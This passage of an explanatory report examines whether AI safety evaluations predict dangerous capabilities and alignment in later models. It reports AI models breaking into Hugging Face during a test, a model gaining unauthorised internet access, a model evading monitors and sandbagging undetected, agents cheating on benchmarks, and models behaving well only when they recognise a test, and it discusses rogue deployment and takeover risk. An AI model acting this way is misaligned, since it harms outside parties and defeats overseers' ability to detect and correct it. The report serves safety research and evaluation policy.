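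Larger trials would help detect smaller effects. If 6.6% of people complete a task without AI, as in the laboratory trial, a standard formula shows that a trial would need a little over 500 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling, and a little over 50 to detect a fivefold increase. The 2025 trial was therefore too small to settle whether AI doubled success, but large enough to be good evidence against a fivefold effect from the models it tested.

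The trials used to fit the regression must also measure practical success. If they test written plans instead, the regression will predict how well people write plans with AI, which the laboratory result suggests could greatly exaggerate their practical success. Vaccaro and her co-authors propose checking how well safe practice tasks predict performance on more dangerous ones, with a minimum correlation of 0.25. That is a low standard for a decision about catastrophic risk, because a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in performance on the dangerous tasks.

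As with any surrogate, the relationship found in old models might not hold for new ones, for example if people become much better at using AI. The METR post recommends an additional series of laboratory trials, about two a year, to validate the benchmarks used between trials. If each trial included several models, it would also provide the data needed for a regression.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

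In biology, automated tests clearly overstated how much mid-2025 models would help novices in a laboratory. The size of the error is uncertain because so few novices in the trial completed the work. More accurate advice from the 2026 models should narrow the gap between test scores and laboratory results, but only another trial can show whether novices turn that advice into completed work.

The software evidence is better but does not establish whether the gap is widening. In METR's study of maintainers, the models' adjusted scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their automated scores, which would mean a widening gap, but the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points. When METR included only models that had led the field at release, the estimated difference fell to 4.1 points and was even less certain. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, improved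 on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and that kind of progress would narrow the gap.

The gap between automated scores and maintainer approval can also shrink because of saturation. Suppose three successive models score 70%, 90% and 98% on automated tests, while maintainers approve 35%, 60% and 80% of their solutions. The gap falls from 35 points to 18, partly because the automated score has almost no room to rise. Forecasters should therefore also track the share of passing solutions that maintainers approve, which rises from 50% to 82% in this example.

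For a forecast, the gap matters mainly as a delay. If automated scores and maintainers' approval both rise by 40 points a year, a 24-point gap means usable code arrives about seven months later than the tests suggest. If approval rises 9.6 points a year more slowly, it takes about nine and a half months to rise the same 24 points. Either delay would give a developer some extra time to prepare, but much less than the low approval rates might suggest.

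## Do tests come early and often enough to act on?

A delay between high test scores and usable ability gives a developer time to prepare only if someone runs the tests soon after the ability appears. Microsoft's safety policy and the European code of practice both allow at most six months between certain reviews of the most capable models. How much ability can grow in that time depends on the rate of progress. Estimates of how long it takes for the length of tasks that models can complete to double range from 89 days to seven months. The table shows the factor by which ability would grow between two tests.

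| Time between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 17 |

A safety buffer of fixed size therefore gives a developer less time to act as progress speeds up. Suppose a developer acts when its models can complete tasks a quarter as long as the length it considers dangerous. Task length must then double twice to reach the dangerous level, which takes 14 months at the slowest rate, 8 months at the middle rate and just under 6 months at the fastest. At the fastest rate, a developer that tests every six months could find a model just below the action level in one test and past the dangerous level in the next.

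The developer also needs time to respond. If an in-depth study takes one month and new safeguards take three, the safeguards could be ready as late as ten months after the ability appears. In that time, ability would grow 2.7 times at the slowest rate, 5.7 times at the middle rate and about 11 times at the fastest, so the fourfold buffer would be enough only at the slowest rate. With a weekly automated test, the whole delay would be a little over four months. Ability would then grow 1.5, 2.1 or 2.7 times, and the same buffer would be enough at all three rates.

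This is a strong argument for frequent tests, but it assumes that the weekly test detects the ability the first time it could.

### Tests that can miss a danger

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of tests that sometimes miss dangerous abilities. The model places all dangers on one scale, y, with higher numbers for more severe dangers. An AI system's true level at time t is yₜ, which evaluators can't observe directly. Tests for levels above yₜ always come back negative, because the system lacks those abilities. Tests for levels below yₜ may detect the ability or miss it. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detects an ability.

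The chance of a miss depends on the *test sensitivity*, r(y). On a very short stretch of the scale, the chance of a detection is about r(y) times the length of the stretch. The estimate can be no higher than some level x only if every test between x and yₜ misses. Multiplying the chances of all those misses gives the probability

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), where the integral runs from x to yₜ.

If the sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, this becomes e^(−k(yₜ − x)). The chance of detecting that a system has crossed a threshold y* is then

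1 − e^(−k(yₜ − y*)).

When the system is one unit past the threshold, the chance of detection is 86% with a sensitivity of 2 and 39% with a sensitivity of 0.5. At two units past, the chances rise to 98% and 63%.

The *bias* is the average estimate minus the true level. With constant sensitivity, its size soon settles near 1/k, so evaluators underestimate the danger by half a unit on average when k is 2 and by two units when k is 0.5. Bova and his co-authors describe this bias as positive, but it is negative under their formula because the estimate can never exceed the true level.

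In the main illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and danger rises by one unit per period. On average, the more sensitive tests detect the crossing half a period late, and the less sensitive ones detect it one and a half periods late. Even the less sensitive tests miss the crossing altogether less than 10% of the time, because they have five periods to catch it.

The results get much worse if evaluators have few tests for the more severe dangers. When the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of never detecting that a system has crossed the threshold is about 10% for evaluators who started with good tests and 40% for those who started with poor ones. If the threshold lies beyond the point where tests become scarce, both groups miss it more than 80% of the time. But evaluators who put all their effort into tests for severe dangers badly underestimate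 the systems that come before. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

Running the same tests more often helps little in this model. A test that missed an ability last month will miss it again this month, and only tests for levels the system has newly reached provide information. Weekly testing gives evaluators this information sooner, but they need new or harder tests to find what the old ones missed.

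Several of the assumptions are doubtful. A single scale can't describe a system that has become much better at hacking and no better at biology. The evaluators also need to know their tests' sensitivity, which, according to the paper, is usually hard to measure. The formula also assumes misses are independent, so its most reassuring results no longer hold if the tests share a blind spot, as in the screening example.

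Bova and his co-authors assume that tests never give false alarms, which keeps the mathematics manageable. This assumption affects the direction of the error more than any other, because it guarantees that the estimate is never too high. Their model therefore can't be evidence that real tests make danger look too small. Real estimates can be too high, as the forecasts of how much AI would help novices probably were in the 2025 biology trial.

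### When money runs short

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates what happens when evaluators can't afford all the tests they need. It extends to 2030 the trend in METR's early data, in which time horizons doubled about every seven months, and assumes a new AI system to test every three months. In the same data, doubling the time a task takes a person roughly doubled the cost of having an AI attempt it. A full evaluation includes tasks ranging from those the system almost always completes to those it almost always fails. When the budget is too small, the simulated evaluators drop the hardest tasks first.

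The simulation compares two ways of turning results into a measure of danger. One is a weighted score, which adds up the success rates, giving harder tasks more weight. The other is METR's 50% time horizon, which comes from a fitted logistic curve. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
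| System's success rate | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Level × success rate | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The system's weighted score is 10. Suppose that is the threshold for raising an alarm. Evaluators with a quarter of the full budget can run only the first five levels, where the same system scores 8.1, so they don't raise the alarm until they test a more capable system. If they can run only the first three levels, even a perfect system scores 6, so they never raise it. Dropping levels 6 and 7 doesn't change the logistic estimate, because the curve still crosses 50% at level 4.

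Bova's simulation produced the same pattern. The logistic method detected the crossing promptly even after large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with a nearly full budget. As the budget shrank, it detected the crossing late or, increasingly often, had not detected it by 2030.

The paper gives the threshold in this simulation as "220 seconds", evidently a misprint for 2²⁰ seconds, since it describes the figure as roughly two weeks. The corrected figure is about 291 hours, or 12 days around the clock. METR's time horizons count working hours, so the threshold is more than seven 40-hour weeks of work.

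The simulation favours the logistic method because the simulated systems succeed and fail according to a logistic curve. Real systems are less regular, and long tasks are scarce. If a system passes nearly every task the evaluators can afford to run, the point where its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond the data, and the logistic method can only extrapolate to it. Budget cuts that remove the hardest tasks make this more likely.

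The weighted score is also Bova's reconstruction of how developers think about severity, not a formula any of them has published. In the example, an evaluator who noticed that two levels were missing could lower the alarm threshold from 10 to 8.1 and lose no time. Developers can easily avoid this error by comparing only scores from the same tasks.

### Days or weeks to test a finished model

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's newest models, compared with months for some earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

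Automation makes it faster to repeat existing tests, but it helps less with designing tests for new abilities, which is the work that raises sensitivity in Bova's model. A company can therefore halve its testing time and still measure everything it did before, yet become more likely to miss a new ability.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares the time outside evaluators get with the European code's recommendation of at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

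According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have three weeks or less can try basic prompts and public benchmarks and will probably find the obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests, build supporting software suited to the model, or repeat a test that went wrong. More time should reduce both missed problems and false alarms, since evaluators can also check whether an alarming result was a mistake. The paper bases these claims on published evaluation reports and earlier research. It doesn't measure how many additional dangerous abilities evaluators find in four weeks compared with one, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

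The drawbacks of waiting are easier to estimate. Even at the fastest rate of progress, ability grows by only about 24% in four weeks, much less than it grows between six-monthly reviews. But the model may change during the test, so the evaluators' findings may apply to a version the company never releases. A company that waits four weeks also gives its competitors a four-week advantage. Bova and his co-authors list competition among the main reasons developers might spend too little on tests for severe dangers.

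Better access can partly make up for a short deadline. For instance, evaluators who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers don't have to estimate them from thousands of attempts. Evaluators who can train the model further are more likely to find abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Charnock and colleagues warn that such access also makes leaks more damaging.

### Harm before release

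Even a long and accurate test comes too late if the harm happens before it starts. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, gives three ways in which this could happen:

- Thieves could take the model as soon as it exists. Taking the model out of service afterwards would not undo the theft.
- Employees could misuse it while only the company has access.
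- The model could pursue aims its developer never intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, during training or internal use.

Manufacturers can test cars and toys shortly before sale because the main danger is to the buyer. METR argues that powerful AI is more like a dangerous pathogen, which needs tight security long before it becomes a product. METR still considers pre-release testing necessary to prevent misuse by customers. It also wants developers to forecast dangerous abilities before training and test for them before widespread internal use at the latest.

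In July 2026, harm came even before internal use, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that the models carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

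OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If so, the safeguards were weaker in the company's own tests than in the products it offered customers.

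Evaluators often weaken a model's safeguards on purpose to elicit its full ability, which makes a test both more informative and more dangerous.

Frequent testing adds to this danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each run of a hacking test has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in an escape. Running the test monthly would give a 1.2% chance of at least one escape in a year, and running it weekly would give a 5.1% chance. The problem hardly affects multiple-choice tests, in which a model has no tools, but anyone arguing for frequent testing should account for this risk when the tests give capable agents access to a computer.

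After the attack, OpenAI temporarily stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and in mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had begun to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the attack.

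The second cause of the pause was OpenAI's finding in August, before Astra's release, that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This finding supports the case for pre-release testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, which happened within about a month of the finding and which no release test could have stopped.

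OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors look for signs of trouble as the model works and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

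A lag of minutes is better than one of months, but developers still need capability tests to find abilities that a model hasn't yet used. Monitoring can reveal that a model is attacking another company, but if nobody has asked the model to help design a pathogen, monitoring can't reveal that it could.

The new arrangements soon had a failure too. On September 20, a model in training used a faulty network setting to gain limited access to the internet. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report, says OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

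California has sued OpenAI over its handling of such events. The attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the figure is right, outsiders learned about only a small part of what happened inside the company before release.

### Reviews that do not wait for release

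Developers and evaluators have proposed several ways to review models earlier. Anthropic's periodic risk reports follow their own schedule, so they can cover a model that the company uses internally but hasn't released. Outsiders have checked some of these reports. When METR reviewed a pilot report in 2025, it used public evidence, internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

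A model can become much more capable between two periodic reports. One remedy is to update the report whenever something important changes. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, European law requires OpenAI to revise its reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new connections to other software increase the risk. But somebody still has to notice the change, which requires frequent tests.

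Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company and see much of what its employees see. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic has given up its right to block what they publish. It may ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR may publicly say whether it thinks a removal was justified.

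OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, and two of the projects deal directly with the period before a finished model exists. ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will study models as they train. In the other two projects, Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

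Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the plan falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The four agreements instead give each group the access its particular project needs. An evaluator with a fixed project may therefore not see an unexpected problem elsewhere in the company until it has become public.

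Embedding also doesn't make evaluators independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, investigate and publish. A group of evaluators has called for a rule barring embedded evaluators from having other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but the two companies already run a joint business group. An evaluator who discovers a danger during a training run can report it, but the published terms don't give them the power to stop the run.

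A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because each new level of capability makes models' behavior hard to predict.

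A developer that stops for a review every six months needs a larger buffer as progress speeds up. If it instead stops each time its models' ability doubles, the buffer has to cover only one doubling between reviews, whether that takes seven months or 89 days. Training also waits while the developer studies the results and builds safeguards, so those delays no longer use up the buffer.

The developer still needs a measure that shows during training when ability has doubled. It must also use evidence from one stage to argue that the next will be safe, which still means predicting a later model from a present one, although the two are closer in ability. A review before each stage also can't prevent harm that begins partway through, as both of OpenAI's incidents did. In November, OpenAI said that it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's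 alignment, and that it now considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. It has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems to find weaknesses.

A company that pauses loses ground to rivals that don't. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, which Anthropic described as unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI now wants common standards that would require every developer to prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass a set level of capability. For the first such level, the main test it proposes is whether people can still monitor what the models do.

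The proposal leaves open who would enforce the levels. It would also rely partly on perplexity, but the figures OpenAI has published were measured on its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Until they can, a rival or regulator would have to take the company's word for when a review was due.

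## Do alignment tests of present models say anything about more capable ones?

A review before each stage of training is useful only if a developer can infer something about the next model from the present one. Developers can usually infer ability by extending a trend, since they consistently try to increase it. Alignment tests measure propensity, such as how often a model deceives users or exceeds its instructions. Propensity need not follow any trend, because a small amount of further training can change it in either direction.

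According to METR (2025), which reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, the company argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk and that the same assessment applied to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic writes that METR and an internal review team both endorsed its assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

### Three ways the risk can grow

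Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a post from an AI safety research organisation, gives three reasons:

- More capable models are more likely to be seriously misaligned, meaning that they strategically deceive their developers and work against them. They can do more reasoning that nobody can read, and their abilities may increasingly come from kinds of training that make misalignment more likely.
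- People give more capable models more work and more access, and check less of what they do.
- More capable models are more likely to succeed if they try to sabotage research, escape control or gain power.

An alignment test mainly provides evidence about how likely a model is to be misaligned, but the overall risk also depends on the model's opportunities to do damage and its ability to succeed. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being seriously misaligned, a 10% chance of getting an opportunity to do great damage if it is, and a 5% chance of succeeding if it tries. The overall risk is 1 in 10,000. If the figures for the next model are 4%, 30% and 20%, the risk is 24 in 10,000. Someone who forecast the change in misalignment perfectly but assumed the other two figures would stay the same would expect the risk to double, when it actually rose 24-fold.

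Redwood's post roughly guesses how large the risk would be if a company made no special effort against misalignment. It rates AI that triples the pace of AI research as about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The equivalent chance is 5% for AI that speeds up research tenfold and 25% for AI that fully automates it. The author calls these numbers very uncertain, and they show what the argument implies but aren't evidence for it.

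The post also predicts that serious misalignment will become plausible well before the overall risk is high, at least if models stop reasoning in readable text. Developers would then have some time to study misaligned models that are too weak or too restricted to do great damage. This is a good reason to test present models, but testing helps only if it detects the misaligned ones.

### Do more capable models behave better?

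Some safety scores rise with ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of twelve ability tests into one ability score for each of 26 chat models, then measured how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Rank correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
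| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | It repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −67% |

Their term "safetywashing" means presenting a gain in ability as progress in safety. A forecaster who extended the ETHICS trend would expect models to keep getting safer, although the test measures only whether a model knows what people consider wrong. On the two tests of propensity, the more capable models did worse. But the models dated from 2024 or earlier, and two tests are too few to establish a general trend.

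Newer work has not found that more capable models are consistently safer or less safe. In *PropensityBench* (2025), the correlation between general ability and safe behaviour was about 0.10. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) had models run simulated businesses and found almost no relationship (−0.07) between their ability rank and how often their messages were misaligned. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared models of different sizes from the same family and found that the larger one was sometimes safer and sometimes less safe.

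*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safety was −0.44 across 21 models but weakened to −0.16 across 40. An apparent trade-off between two other safety measures also disappeared as models were added, with the correlation moving from −0.64 across seven models to +0.02 across 18. A developer looking for a trend in its own last few models has even less data.

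The scoring rule also affects how strongly a benchmark correlates with capability. In one benchmark from the same study, models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, the test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly labeled harmless correlated at only 0.16. A model that labeled every record unsafe would get a headline score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

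These results mean that knowing how capable the next model will be is little help in predicting whether it will behave better. A useful forecast might still be possible if it also used details of the model's training, which the developer knows and outsiders usually don't.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make alignment appear to improve while it gets worse. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for three successive models, assuming that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test.

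| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves when it does not recognise a test | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Recognises the test | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Misbehaves in the test overall | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |

A forecaster who saw only the last row would expect the fourth model to be even safer. Real models may behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test, so evidence that a model recognises a test doesn't by itself show that its good result is false.

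Models can become more aware that they are being tested during training that has nothing to do with safety. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Schoen and Nitishinskaya about OpenAI's o3. The rate at which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. These figures come from one training run of one model and cover only what the model wrote.

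A model may also distinguish tests from ordinary use without showing it in its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) searched the internal activity of six open models for a signal that separates benchmark questions from real users' messages. It found one in every model, with an accuracy measure above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the signal barely predicted which answers did. The signal may also partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat.

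Researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness grows with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured a similar signal in 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. It reports that the signal strengthens along a smooth curve as models grow, which would let developers forecast it. But the study excluded the Qwen models because their results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. In Qwen 2.5, the signal rose, fell and partly recovered as size increased. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion.

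Size alone is therefore a poor basis for a forecast. Training probably matters as much as size, since o3's awareness rose while its size stayed the same, and Heidari and her co-authors found a clearer signal in two models after their first round of fine-tuning. None of these studies of internal signals covered a leading commercial model.

Evaluation awareness has already weakened the case that at least one leading model is safe. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly about how sensitive its alignment assessment was. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without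 a major incident. A developer forecasting how a future model will behave has no such record. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of another leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

In a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, METR also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that these companies' agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. The alignment evidence was therefore not good enough to rule out a motive.

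*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that if a model's behaviour depends on anything that distinguishes tests from real use, models with different aims can give identical results in any finite set of tests. This is true whether the model is being strategic or has learned an accidental pattern. On this argument, behavioural tests alone cannot prove alignment, but they can still provide evidence, especially when evaluators make them hard to tell from ordinary work. One research priority in the *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio and colleagues, is developing evaluations that still work when a model can recognise them as tests.

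### How long a reassuring result lasted

Many leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. In March 2026, OpenAI published tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the models could not reliably control their reasoning even when told to, which suggested that monitoring would remain useful.

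Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra controlled its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast gives control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The March result may have been right about the models OpenAI tested, but it poorly predicted how a model released in September would behave.

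When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that its concerns come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text.

OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. Both claims can be true, but the number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80%, Sol would receive 80 flags. Astra could receive 40 because it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 80%, or because it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40%.

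Astra also does better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, and monitors can check a model's actions as well as its reasoning, so a real improvement is the more likely explanation. But the improvement may not carry over to the next model. OpenAI reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The trend towards less readable reasoning may continue. Astra uses a "looped" design, which can let a model do more of its processing before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. That would strengthen Redwood's first reason for expecting more misalignment and make the misalignment harder to detect.

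### Failures that developers can repair now

Testing present models is still worthwhile if it helps developers find fixes that also work on later ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for such fixes to ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and making claims that a source does not support.

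For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried to do better. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

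A rise from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5. The researchers combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. Shares of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by raising the score on only the easiest benchmark.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best methods beat the researchers' best ones, though the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The study's researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

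This is good evidence that a repair can carry over to a larger model. But the researchers applied each method again to the larger model and measured the result, so this isn't evidence that a small model's failure rate predicts a larger one's. The original models were also small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

A further experiment was closer to the situation developers face. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using an early version that had already had some alignment training. After 60 hours and only about 2,400 training examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The speed of the change is encouraging for efforts to repair such failures, but it also shows that developers may learn little about a finished model by testing an unfinished one.

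Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers use that kind of training to make models more capable, and o3's evaluation awareness rose during it.

### Failures without a test

Success on measured failures would be good evidence about unmeasured ones if they all had the same cause. There is some sign of a common factor. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), differences in ability explained 43% to 50% of the variation in models' performance on two alignment tasks. Another 39% came from a tendency that was independent of ability and fairly consistent across different kinds of task.

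Other results suggest that good behaviour on one test mainly predicts good behaviour on tests for similar failures. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests. But three benchmarks of different kinds of safety ranked the same 18 models differently. When *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models on severe risks, eight ranked first on at least one benchmark and none ranked first on more than two.

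The automated researchers had the same limitation. Agents that trained against a single benchmark did not find a fix that worked more widely, even for the same failure. Chen and his co-authors also warn that fixing one failure can worsen another, so in the Claude experiment they rejected any method that made any of the ten failures significantly worse. That safeguard cannot cover failures that have no test.

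Alignment failures that present tests miss may be the most important ones for a forecast. Researchers build benchmarks for problems they have already seen, and a problem that becomes dangerous in a stronger model may be too minor in a weak one for anyone to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research done by AI could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even without sabotage. A developer would then be wrongly confident that it had aligned the next model.

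### Putting the extrapolation to the test

Developers can check whether alignment results carry over to more capable models by trying to predict how those models will fail. Chen and his co-authors suggest training a system to predict the failures of one generation of models using only information from the generation before. More simply, a developer could start by recording the failure rates it expects from a new model before training it, then comparing them with the rates it finds.

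| What to compare | Supports extrapolation | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and measured failure rates | Predictions stay close over several generations, including after a change of design | Rates reverse or jump without warning |
| Behaviour in tests and in real use | Rates match when monitors are equally good at catching failures in both | Models fail more often in use, or when a test is harder to recognise |
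| Repairs before and after further training | Improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning | Old failures return |
| Failures found after release | Most are kinds that earlier tests covered | Serious ones are of kinds nobody tested for |

The predictions should also be more accurate than assuming that the next model will behave like the last one. If a developer predicts whether each of ten failures will become more or less common, it has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right by guessing, provided the failures are independent. They probably aren't, because one change in training can affect several at once. Accurate predictions for a single generation of models are therefore not enough to show that the developer's predictions are reliable.

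Astra's greater control over its reasoning already counts against extrapolation on the first comparison. The Hugging Face attack, in which models attacked a real company when a test gave them an unplanned opportunity, counts against it on the second. A long run of accurate predictions about common failures would make forecasts of those failures more credible, but it would be much weaker evidence about how a model will behave when it first has the ability and access to do something no earlier model could.

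## Do developers' judgements follow the automated scores?

Even an accurate forecast of a model's failures matters only if it influences the people who decide on safeguards and releases. They can trust a misleading score, set a score aside because they trust something else more, such as an expert's impression, or decide on a release first and then read an ambiguous score as support for it. A better test would help people who had trusted a bad score, but it might make no difference to a company that had already decided to release the model.

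Outsiders usually see only the published scores and the decision, so the most useful cases are those where a developer has explained how it weighed the evidence.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

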